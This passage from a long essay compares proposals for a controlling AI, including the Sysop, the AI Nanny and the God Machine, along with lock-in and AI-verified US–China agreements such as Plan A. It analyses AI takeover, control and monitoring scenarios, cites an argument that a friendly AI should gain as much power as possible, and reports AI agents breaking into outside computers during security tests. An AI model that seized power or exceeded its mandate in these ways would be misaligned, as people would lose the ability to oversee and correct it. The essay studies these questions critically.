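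Goertzel (2011) later proposed a temporary version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* The AI would be about as far above people as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would prevent technologies that threatened its ability to do its job. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly becoming more intelligent, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. It would have to give up control within 200 years. The academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers an AI that would hold back superintelligence for ever.

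The narrowest design is the God Machine, a thought experiment by the philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds. When someone is about to decide to murder, torture or rape, the machine makes that person change their mind or forget about it. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft and tax evasion.

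| Design | What it forbids | Who sets the rules | Whether anyone can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Attacking others, or creating minds in order to abuse them | The AI, which works out what its basic values require | Only with its cooperation, once it is mature |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Whatever people's extrapolated wishes agree in ruling out | Everyone's extrapolated wishes, through a procedure that programmers write | It shuts itself down if those wishes oppose it or are too chaotic |
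| Singularity Steward | Dangerous technologies, including rivals to itself | Its builders; a move to more advanced technology needs the consent of the Steward and the vast majority of people | Goertzel gives no procedure, but expects it to depend on people for its survival |
| AI Nanny | Technologies that threaten its goals | Its developers, preferably through an open international process | No, but it must hand over control within 200 years |
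| God Machine | Murder, torture, rape and comparable acts | Its makers, and perhaps an elected assembly for borderline cases | Savulescu and Persson give no procedure |

The God Machine is not quite a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it doesn't tax people or allocate territory. But it shows that an all-powerful enforcer could be controversial even if it did very little.

### A biologist with a virus

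Suppose a biologist knows how to make a virus that would kill most of humanity, and is about to start.

Under the God Machine, she would change her mind or lose the thought at the moment of deciding to kill, and would never reach the laboratory or know that anything had happened. The Singularity Steward might also catch her at this stage if it could scan brains, and could alter hers if it thought she would try again. The AI Nanny would have to detect her plan from her purchases and movements, and could then lock the doors of the building or send a robot to stop her. The Sysop could wait longest, because it controls matter itself and her equipment would not make the virus.

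An AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would have no rule about viruses until it had consulted people's wishes, but it would find ample agreement on one because nearly everyone wants to stay alive. It might even claim to act on the biologist's behalf. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes is never a good reason to kill. It concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

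The designs would treat the biologist differently if she meant no harm. Suppose she works for a government and believes it will keep the virus as a deterrent that nobody will ever use. She hasn't decided to murder anyone, so the God Machine might let her finish and act only against whoever later decided to release the virus. Persson and Savulescu add that one could also imagine the God Machine preventing atrocities that people commit unintentionally. The Steward and the Nanny would stop her at the outset, because they forbid the technology whatever she intends.

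They would also stop a colleague from switching on a new AI that was safer than the one in charge. Goertzel accepts this drawback. If researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years of the Nanny's rule, humanity would have to wait another 180 years, but he replies that people would be having a pretty good time meanwhile.

A controlling AI that forbids technologies has to obstruct many harmless people. If it forbids only harmful acts, the weapons will already exist, so it has to stop every attempt to use them.

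### Whether a minimal enforcer coerces anyone

Yudkowsky is right that an omnipotent AI need not be meddlesome, but acting rarely would do little to reduce the power it needs. To guarantee that nobody anywhere is building a rival or torturing captive minds, it must be able to look into every laboratory and overpower whoever is inside, even if it uses these abilities only once a century.

The God Machine makes no threats, so it does not meet Nozick's conditions for coercion. Neither would a machine that silently disabled weapons, or a robber who could delete your wish to keep your wallet, though few people would consider the robber less blameworthy for it. Under Anderson's approach, coercion depends on the power to enforce, so all five designs are coercive.

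Such an order would not begin voluntarily either. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI invents nanotechnology, turns itself into the Sysop and spreads its machines across the Earth before it offers everyone a choice between staying on Earth and moving into a computer with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. Nobody can choose a world without a Sysop. Yudkowsky also wrote that if a project found its AI rising very rapidly, and the public was still likely to panic, he would want the project to tell one adviser at his institute and nobody else, not even him. Goertzel acknowledges that installing an AI Nanny would take either a single party acting without everyone else's permission, or closer cooperation between the most powerful governments than exists today. Even with cooperation, the less powerful governments might have no say.

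"Minimal" rules also tend to grow. In a footnote, Yudkowsky considers people who copy themselves so fast that humanity is destitute within seconds. He would require anyone who creates a new citizen to hand over a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power. The rule is sensible, but it limits reproduction, which goes well beyond stopping lasers. The AI Nanny's mandate to prevent threats to its own work is broader still. It could cover a method of communication that the Nanny couldn't read, since people might use it to plan something dangerous.

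A minimal enforcer is therefore coercive in the sense that matters for comparing world orders, and its defenders would do better to argue that the coercion is justified. Coercing the biologist with the virus plainly is justified, but it is harder to say what everyone else would lose.

### The freedom to fall

The bioethicist John Harris has the best-known objection. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argued that education and general improvements in thinking make people better more reliably than drugs or genes that target moral emotions. He appeals to a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". If people cannot fall, the thought goes, there is no virtue in their standing. The philosopher Thomas Douglas also discusses the line in his reply, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. In *Moral Blindness*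 (2016), Harris asks whether anything that removed the ability to choose to be good could count as a moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu can concede that last point, since they reserve the term for changes to people's motives, and the God Machine only removes the ability to do wrong. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, they defend the machine by noting that the law already forbids serious crime on pain of punishment. They argue that the machine only makes impossible what people were never free to do, and that if this is a loss, the absence of murder victims outweighs it. The same review cites David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, and Bronstein, who doubts the trade is worth making on a large scale. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) thinks a careful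 reading of the freedom to fall might withstand the God Machine argument, but that defenders of this freedom still have to explain why it is worth more than good behaviour.

Critics of a controlling AI will struggle to defend the freedom to murder and torture. Harris objects that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes, but few parents would want someone left free to murder their child so that the murderer could learn from it. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could learn from smaller mistakes.

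The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because people can break a law, and some laws should be broken. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the machine removes the ability to commit the forbidden acts as well as the permission, and think the horror of the acts justifies this. That answer depends on the list of forbidden acts being right. One act they would permanently prevent is the killing of innocent, non-consenting people, so the machine would have to judge who is innocent, whether a fetus or a patient in an irreversible coma is a person, and what counts as consent. People have argued about these questions for centuries, and under a law they can continue to do so.

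Another reply is that hardly anyone would notice. Persson and Savulescu use the example of a man in a locked room who doesn't know it is locked. If he stays because he likes it there, he stays freely, since the lock had no part in his decision. Most people never seriously plan a murder, so the God Machine would never intervene in their thinking, and their decisions would be as free as before.

This works only while people don't know about the lock. But when Harris asks how anyone could regulate or challenge the machine, Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly, which would require the public to know about it. Once people know that the machine exists, anyone who drops a violent plan has to wonder whether they or the machine made that decision. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises a related problem, that people could no longer tell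 when they or anyone else deserved praise for holding back from a terrible act. It is hard to see how the machine could be both unnoticed and accountable.

A deeper objection is that people might be unfree under the God Machine even if it acted only against immoral choices. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues this in *Better living through chemistry*, drawing on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being under anyone's domination. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow's argument is strongest if somebody can change the machine's rules. If nobody can, people need not fear a master's whims, but mistakes in the rules can't be corrected.

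In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) proposes keeping people and AI roughly equal in intelligence and objects to creating any agent that decides humanity's fate. He thinks this would be wrong "at whatever scale and in whatever context", even if the agent were perfectly safe, because the longing to determine one's own life is the core of being human. The objection is too broad as a general principle, since parents and elected governments also decide a great deal for other people. It is more convincing for decisions that a population cannot revisit, because people who can reconsider a bad choice still govern themselves.

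Yudkowsky would answer that his later design never puts humanity under an outside power, because its rules come from people's own wishes. But he also warns humans against claiming to know what other people really want. If a man named Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, Fred's answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real will. He exempts the AI because it would predict people far more reliably and would lack our evolved urge to run other people's lives. Fred cannot check either claim, so he would be in the same position as with the politician.

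### Wrong goals

All of this assumes that the AI enforces what its designers intended. Yudkowsky thought the most likely failure was far worse than a nanny state. Programmers who trained an AI with pictures of smiling people might get one that filled the Solar System with tiny smiley faces, killing everyone in the process, rather than one that kept everyone happy.

Even if an AI understood its instructions perfectly, those instructions might leave out most of what people care about. Yudkowsky points out that people have hundreds of motives. An AI with good copies of only ten would sacrifice the others whenever they got in the way. He and Goertzel both mention Jack Williamson's stories about robots that protect people from all harm but care nothing for their liberty. Goertzel replies that a Steward could value free will as much as happiness. That addresses the flaw Williamson noticed, but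 the Steward's values could still have flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

Goertzel argues that an AI Nanny would be easier to get right than a superintelligence, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while rewriting itself. This is an advantage, but according to *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. For example, one of the Nanny's goals is to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance. To do this, it would have to work out what billions of people would think about something they had never heard of. This is a smaller version of the extrapolation that Yudkowsky proposes and Goertzel considers hopelessly speculative.

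Inspecting the predicted outcome before the AI acted would catch some errors. Yudkowsky considered giving this task to a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who could answer only yes or no. But he saw that a judge horrified by the future might have found a fatal error or might just be reacting with the values of his own time. A typical American of 1800 who could see the country in 2000 would have found much of it appalling, including some of its moral progress.

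### Captured controls

The AI's goals might also be exactly what its builders wanted. Goertzel wrote in 2004 that if anyone ever builds a Steward, it will most likely be a power bloc pursuing its own interests. In 2011 he argued that the Nanny's developers would have good reason not to secretly program it to obey them, because people who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them to get it. This isn't very reassuring, because their enemies could suspect a password whether or not one existed. Leaving it out would not protect the developers, and including it would at least let them use the AI to defend themselves. His other suggestion, to develop the system openly through an international and democratic process, is much better.

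Yudkowsky tried to remove the motive for capture. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely didn't want to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include all of humanity in the extrapolation. They would want him to do the same, so he adopted the advice. Rival projects that reasoned this way would have less to fight over. Yudkowsky knew that the argument would not persuade someone who wants to own the world. He also granted that even fair-minded programmers would influence everything that followed by choosing the starting procedure.

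An off switch would give whoever controlled it much of the AI's power, because they could threaten to use it. Requiring the consent of many independent parties would make the switch harder to capture but slower to use in an emergency. Without a switch, a captured or mistaken AI would stay in charge.

### Whether power corrupts machines

Defenders of a controlling AI often say that it would be safer than any human ruler. In 2001, Yudkowsky answered Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts by arguing that people abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that a designed mind would have no such history. He concluded that a friendly AI should acquire as much power as possible as fast as it could, but strictly on the condition that only humans are corruptible. Goertzel agrees with him about the dictum and sees no reason why a system would become greedy if its architecture makes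 it pursue certain goals.

They may be right about greed, but an AI does not have to be greedy to exceed its authority. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation during security tests. In Anthropic's cases the tests were misconfigured, so human error was partly to blame. The reports show that a system can go beyond its mandate simply by pursuing a task, though they are not evidence that the systems wanted power for its own sake. A controlling AI would have a much larger task, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it.

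Goertzel expected advanced AI to come from systems with explicitly written goals. He admitted that it might be much harder to turn an AI into a Nanny if its designers understood its inner workings poorly. Developers instead train today's leading systems on huge amounts of data, and can't look up the systems' goals in a written list.

### How an order could become permanent

Bad governments have always ended eventually. Rulers die, their heirs have other ideas, officials stop obeying, and people reinterpret the founding texts. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, could remove these causes of change. The result would be lock-in, where values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time.

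A digital system can preserve its goals by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a given piece of data has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each check, and errors are independent. The chance that most copies are wrong is then about three in a million with three copies and about one in 100 million with five. A few more copies make the risk negligible even over very long periods.

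The meaning of a text can drift even when its wording is preserved, as happens with constitutions. The institution could therefore also store minds, either AI systems that understood the founders' intentions or detailed computer emulations of the founders, and restart them to answer new questions. It could also staff itself with AI systems whose loyalty it had tested, use others of the same kind to watch them, and replace any that drifted with a fresh copy. Spreading its copies far apart would reduce the threat from natural disasters. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, provided that no outside power was strong enough to overthrow it.

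This argument is about technical feasibility. It doesn't show that anyone would want to build such an institution or that its founders would get its goals right, and it implies that any mistakes they made would last as long as the institution.

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that the effects of present choices may not wash out over the long run. Institutions run by AI are one of his reasons, but he gives others that don't depend on a single institution with fixed goals. On his account, an order could last even if nobody had set out to make it permanent. Rulers who no longer aged would not need heirs. People who could redesign themselves or their descendants might fix their own values in place. Technological change, which has upset many old regimes, might slow to a stop once people had invented nearly everything worth inventing.

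Persson and Savulescu deliberately allow a little lock-in. Their elected assembly could reclassify borderline acts, but if its members were about to permit the killing of innocents, the machine would change their minds too. Yudkowsky tried hardest to avoid lock-in. He rejected an AI that would simply grant each person's separate wishes, because people could never move from that arrangement to another, whereas a collective procedure could always choose to become an individual one. He wanted the starting procedure to do nothing that people couldn't reverse.

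The AI Nanny's 200-year limit is a weak safeguard against permanent control, because the Nanny has to hand power to a more intelligent AI and nothing in its goals requires it to give control back to people. If nobody has worked out how to build a safe superintelligence by then, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years. He answers only "Oops" when an imagined critic asks what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

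### Handing over control a little at a time

People could end up under a controlling AI without anyone seizing power or launching a Nanny. Suppose governments let AI systems run the power grid, then the supply of food and medicine, then policing and defence. At each step the AI does the job better than people did, voters approve, and the decision is still reversible. After 50 years, the engineers and officers who knew how to do the work have retired, and no one has trained replacements. The systems have also grown too fast and complex for a person to supervise. Parliament still has the legal right to switch them off, but if it did, hospitals would close and cities would run out of food within days.

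No one in this story has used force or made a threat, so the path is consent-based. But the people at the end of it are no freer to leave than if a Sysop had arrived overnight. It is also hard to say when anyone should have objected, because each step was an improvement and the loss of control came from all the steps together. Goertzel's renewals could work the same way. A generation that had lived under the Nanny for 200 years would be voting on whether to keep the only government it had known, with little idea of how to run the world without it.

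Goertzel expected his Steward to depend on people for its survival, which would give them some power over it. In a gradual handover, people come to depend on the AI instead. They could keep the handover reversible by continuing to train engineers, doctors and soldiers who can manage without the AI, and by regularly practising working without it. That would be expensive, and it would seem more wasteful every year that the AI worked well.

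## Agreements between states that AI systems verify and enforce

States could agree on a common rule and use AI systems to verify or enforce compliance, instead of putting a controlling AI in charge. They would join voluntarily but would face force if they later broke the rule.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument that the world may need rules this strong. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. In one example, quoted in Hanson's post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Leo Szilard realises that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of current. If they failed, the bombing might stop only when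 nobody had the materials for another bomb.

The world is exposed because states can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, and nobody can reliably stop states from doing dangerous things that serve their own interests. The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible remedies: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks general protection would require both the policing, to stop individuals such as a lone bomb-maker, and the governance, to prevent wars between states.

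*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But if a million people could make the weapon and each had a one in a million chance of wanting to use it, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would want to. States might also cause a catastrophe that none of them wanted. The essay also questions whether technology must keep advancing, but stopping it everywhere would take a great deal of global governance.

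Closing the gaps would create another danger, because a government able to stop every bomb-maker could also suppress all its opponents. Bostrom discusses such costs, and a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that he is more cautious than many critics suppose, since he says the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

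### Why a promise is not enough

If superintelligence is a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, states could agree not to race towards it. But the leading state would have to keep its promises even after it became strong enough to break them.

Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10, so fighting is worth 40 to each. In five years, AI will raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent. War will then be worth nothing to the follower, which will have to accept whatever the leader offers. The leader could promise now to give the follower 45 permanently and keep 55, which would be better for both than fighting. But the leader will have no reason to keep this promise in five years. The follower knows this and may therefore attack now.

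In the commitment problem, a rising power can't guarantee that it will keep an agreement once it is stronger, so a declining power may prefer to fight while it still can. Von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

An agreement could avoid the problem by stopping the leader from pulling further ahead. The follower would then need to check only the leader's current actions. An agreement could also give the follower a hostage, something valuable that it could destroy if the leader cheated.

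### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, combined both methods in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States makes wise choices throughout, while other countries behave as the group thinks they really would, which includes trying to cheat. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

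The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed a little to the scenario, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power plants produce. The scenario's estimate is that this search would find 98.5 percent of the chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

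The countries first pause all new training. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they probably verify this by checking that chips are running only existing models. Once training resumes, developers must publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models, but they don't have to release the weights. Monitoring devices in the data centres let both governments see what research is under way. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimated in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that it would add at most about 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

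Both countries then raise a ceiling on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AIs at that level to work on alignment, which means making AIs reliably pursue the goals people want them to have. AIs from other companies and countries watch each system and report suspicious behaviour to human monitors. If nobody solves alignment, the pause can continue.

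The new data centres serve as hostages. China builds its own in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, because the rival can easily reach each host with military force. If the deal dissolves, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys the computers to keep them out of American hands. The roles are reversed in Mongolia. The proposal's name for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The destruction is meant to return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, so that neither gains by signing, building up and leaving.

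Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what a government is planning. A reliable lie detector could help, because each side could ask the other's officials and engineers about hidden projects. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo mentioned open-source lie detectors as one development that could leave the world better prepared to build superintelligence after a few decades. A lie detector would still miss projects that the people questioned didn't know about, and leaders could refuse to be tested. A dictator could also use it to find dissidents.

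Some military uses of AI would be hard to cover even with good inspections. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify some international AI agreements, but that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would face severe political obstacles. An agreement that covers only data centres could work perfectly and still leave both armies free to build drones.

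### Stopping altogether

Plan S, an alternative in the scenario, is to stop developing more capable AI. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to it but thinks even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and the race would then restart. Arms treaties give some reason for this fear. Alexander notes that the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before breaking down, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

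The authors say that the choice depends on how long a deal would last and whether more capable AIs would help with safety. If the deal is stable and those AIs would be dangerous or useless, Plan S is better. If the deal is fragile and they would be safe and helpful, the world should use its limited time to build them. The best versions of Plan S, in the authors' view, pause for several years while people work out how to resume safely, which makes them quite similar to Plan A. (Some commenters wanted to spend a longer pause raising human intelligence.)

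The most detailed proposal for stopping comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers could not train another model with that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

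The agreement would also ban clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Running at 40 percent of the H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a legal private cluster could therefore break the approval rule, but would struggle to train anything above the absolute limit without combining many clusters.

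A fixed limit on training computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a training run of 10^24 operations in ten years would match a run about 1,000 times larger today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They acknowledge that the halt would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that governments don't currently have the will to adopt it.

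Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thinks Plan A as written would probably fail because people and AIs working together on alignment would reach wrong answers. But in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he adds that trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

### If the deal collapses

Plan A holds back software while the supply of chips keeps growing. Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. From the start of the deal, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than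 a day if it broke down in 2040.

Everything therefore depends on destroying the computers in time, and Davidson doubts that governments would do it. Suppose the United States secretly starts an intelligence explosion and China finds out. China can destroy the American data centres, but it will lose its own, and the United States may already have copied its new AI elsewhere. Each country also keeps some older computers in storage. The United States has many more, so mutual destruction would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth. China might do better to join the race than to destroy the data centres.

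The deal also places chip factories and robots where the rival can destroy them, since otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild its data centres. By then, these factories and robots make up most of the physical economy. A government would have to wreck its own country's economy within days, possibly on disputed evidence, to prevent a disaster. The commitment problem therefore returns, because both sides would want to make this threat beforehand but might not want to carry it out.

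Davidson suggests getting round this by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of any country that broke the treaty, without asking a human. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. A government might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, destroying everyone's chips would give China an advantage. It also notes that radar can detect missiles in the air, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way.

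The AI Futures Project replies that a war after the deal collapsed would be no worse than any other war with AI. That is plausible only if most of the extra computers are gone. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the project accepts that a version that limited chips instead of algorithms could avoid this build-up of computers and might be easier to enforce. Davidson leans towards limiting chips first, because adding chips later is easier than persuading people to destroy them.

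### Hidden projects and better algorithms

A hidden project can't copy a chip factory as it could an algorithm, but limiting chips has its own drawback, because a country can divert some before the deal begins. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China started a year ahead, it could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them later. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that such a programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the deal has to achieve Plan A's aims before then.

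A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* fears that this calculation leaves out a radically better algorithm. If a human brain does about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as one H100, then 1.5 million chips might run a great many brain-like minds. The project replies that this is why it wants to hold back algorithms while letting chips multiply where inspectors can see them. A reply under the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post adds that sudden breakthroughs that need far less computing power than the leading projects use have been rare. This is somewhat reassuring over one decade, but much less so for a halt that has to last several.

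Another commenter wanted to ban researchers from publishing advances and to keep Chinese officials in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, at all times. Kokotajlo answered that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims, though he was open to stricter rules if there were the political will for them. Another participant asked what would happen once both governments knew of an algorithm efficient enough to run in secret. The commenter who proposed the ban conceded that this would still be very bad news, and that the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

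The risk that an agreement will collapse is a reason to limit chips, whereas the risk of hidden projects is a reason to limit algorithms. MIRI's agreement restricts both, but it has to last until researchers solve alignment without help from more capable AI. This is a serious weakness if a deal is likely to break down within a decade.

### Whether the two sides would sign

Verification can't settle how much power each side should have. Plan A, for example, offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

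*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may not expect to fall behind. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else. A Plan A author replied that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but the United States would have more. In general, the side that is falling behind wants a deal, so agreement is most likely when neither side is sure who is ahead.

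The critique's most damaging point is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi gives way. The author replied that the project had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and considered even this arrangement better than none. That may be true, but two governments that can destroy most of each other's economies would surely want to know how their disagreements will be settled. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and that he sees roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

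As of early October 2026, the United States and China had agreed to much less. The podcast *AI, Honestly* described the result of a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing as a "real, and thin" system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Such a system could help in an emergency or lead to something larger, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

### One rule or one ruler

Plan A creates no singleton in the 2030s, because it is designed without a single agency at the top. Each country regulates its own companies, and either superpower can end the arrangement. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project denies that it wants a central planner and says it is aiming for a "peaceful, multipolar world", which is a fair description of the plan during that decade.

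It fits the 2040s less well. Alexander explains that around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what he calls the sovereignty layer of government. Human leaders still decide everyday policy, but if one of them tries to stage a coup or launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. The scenario's supplements also discuss how to auction galaxies, and Bostrom's definition includes the power to allocate territory.

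Alexander expects different countries' AIs to have different values and to settle their conflicts by bargaining. The world remains multipolar as long as any of these AIs can abandon a bargain and build up its own forces. But if the bargains bind them all permanently, the AIs are one agency in Bostrom's broad sense, and the states' arms-control treaty will have led to a singleton.

MIRI's agreement would create an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. This is formally closer to a single agency, but it would govern only AI and last only as long as both countries supported it. Plan S also needs a shared rule without requiring a shared government. Davidson's automatic bombers would be a controlling AI with one narrow task. They would not be a singleton, but neither superpower could safely defy them.

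Strengthening a weak agreement tends to bring it closer to a singleton. A court that settles disputes needs some way to make the superpowers obey it, and a threat that nobody can call off has to be outside human control. States that want to avoid a singleton may have to accept an agreement that can fail.

The two founders would join by consent, although China might sign mainly because it feared being left behind. Other states would have less choice. Under Plan A they get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He adds that including them isn't strictly necessary because they can't do much with AI on their own. One reason they can't is that the superpowers control who may buy chips. If a state refused the deal and tried to build its own AI, the superpowers would block it, which counts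 as coercion on Zimmerman's test.

Scher and colleagues are more open about this. They would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, use economic sanctions if necessary, and expect the coalition to be able to suppress dangerous AI development elsewhere. Scher justifies this in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If he is right, a state that insists on building one has no better claim to be left alone than the biologist with the virus. But two rich countries will have denied everyone else a useful technology if he is wrong.

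The rules would also bind people who never agreed to them. MIRI's agreement would bar researchers from pursuing certain ideas, and Plan A would let governments read much of what people ask their AIs. Plan A includes a system in which providers don't keep customers' requests, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this system covers only a small share of computing power and that nothing forces governments to respect it. Plan A's author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except Plan S. That may be right, but citizens of a dictatorship still couldn't refuse the monitoring or vote to end it.

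## Whether everyone's intelligence could be raised together

Agreements between states hold AI back until people are ready for it. Enhancement would instead make people more intelligent, so that neither an AI nor any group of humans could get far ahead. Cortese, who objected to creating any agent that decides humanity's fate, calls his plan for this the "Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion".

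He assumes that an agent's control over the world depends roughly on its intelligence. A superintelligence is then dangerous only because everyone else is less intelligent, and it would stop being dangerous if everyone else caught up. His plan begins with a seed AI, meaning an AI that can rewrite itself to become more intelligent:

1. The AI raises its intelligence by a limited amount.
2. It devises a test, comparable to the Turing test, that shows whether humans are as intelligent as it is.
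3. It finds a way to raise human brains to its level with neurotechnology, biotechnology or nanotechnology.
4. When humans pass the test, it moves on to its next increment.

If this worked, people and AIs would all become superintelligent compared with their predecessors, but not compared with one another. Cortese also expects many equal minds to produce better answers than one superior mind, because they would reach conclusions independently and then argue about them.

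### Why the AI would wait

An AI can improve itself without improving anyone else, so its designers would have to give it a reason to wait for humans. Cortese suggests making human enhancement a sub-goal of the AI's own improvement. He argues that the AI has to solve many problems before each increment anyway, and might have had to solve more in a different universe, so it could treat enhancing humans as one more problem. But the AI could skip this problem and still improve, which it couldn't do if it lacked something it needed, such as memory. It will wait only if enhancing humans first is one of its goals, and that goal has to survive every time it rewrites itself.

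This conflicts with the rest of his argument. Cortese presents the plan as a way to avoid designing goals that survive repeated self-modification, and he thinks it is wrong to hold a self-modifying mind to goals that others chose for it. But the rule about waiting is itself a goal that others chose for the AI, and the AI will keep waiting only if the rule survives every rewrite. Ensuring that it does would require solving the problem Cortese hoped to avoid.

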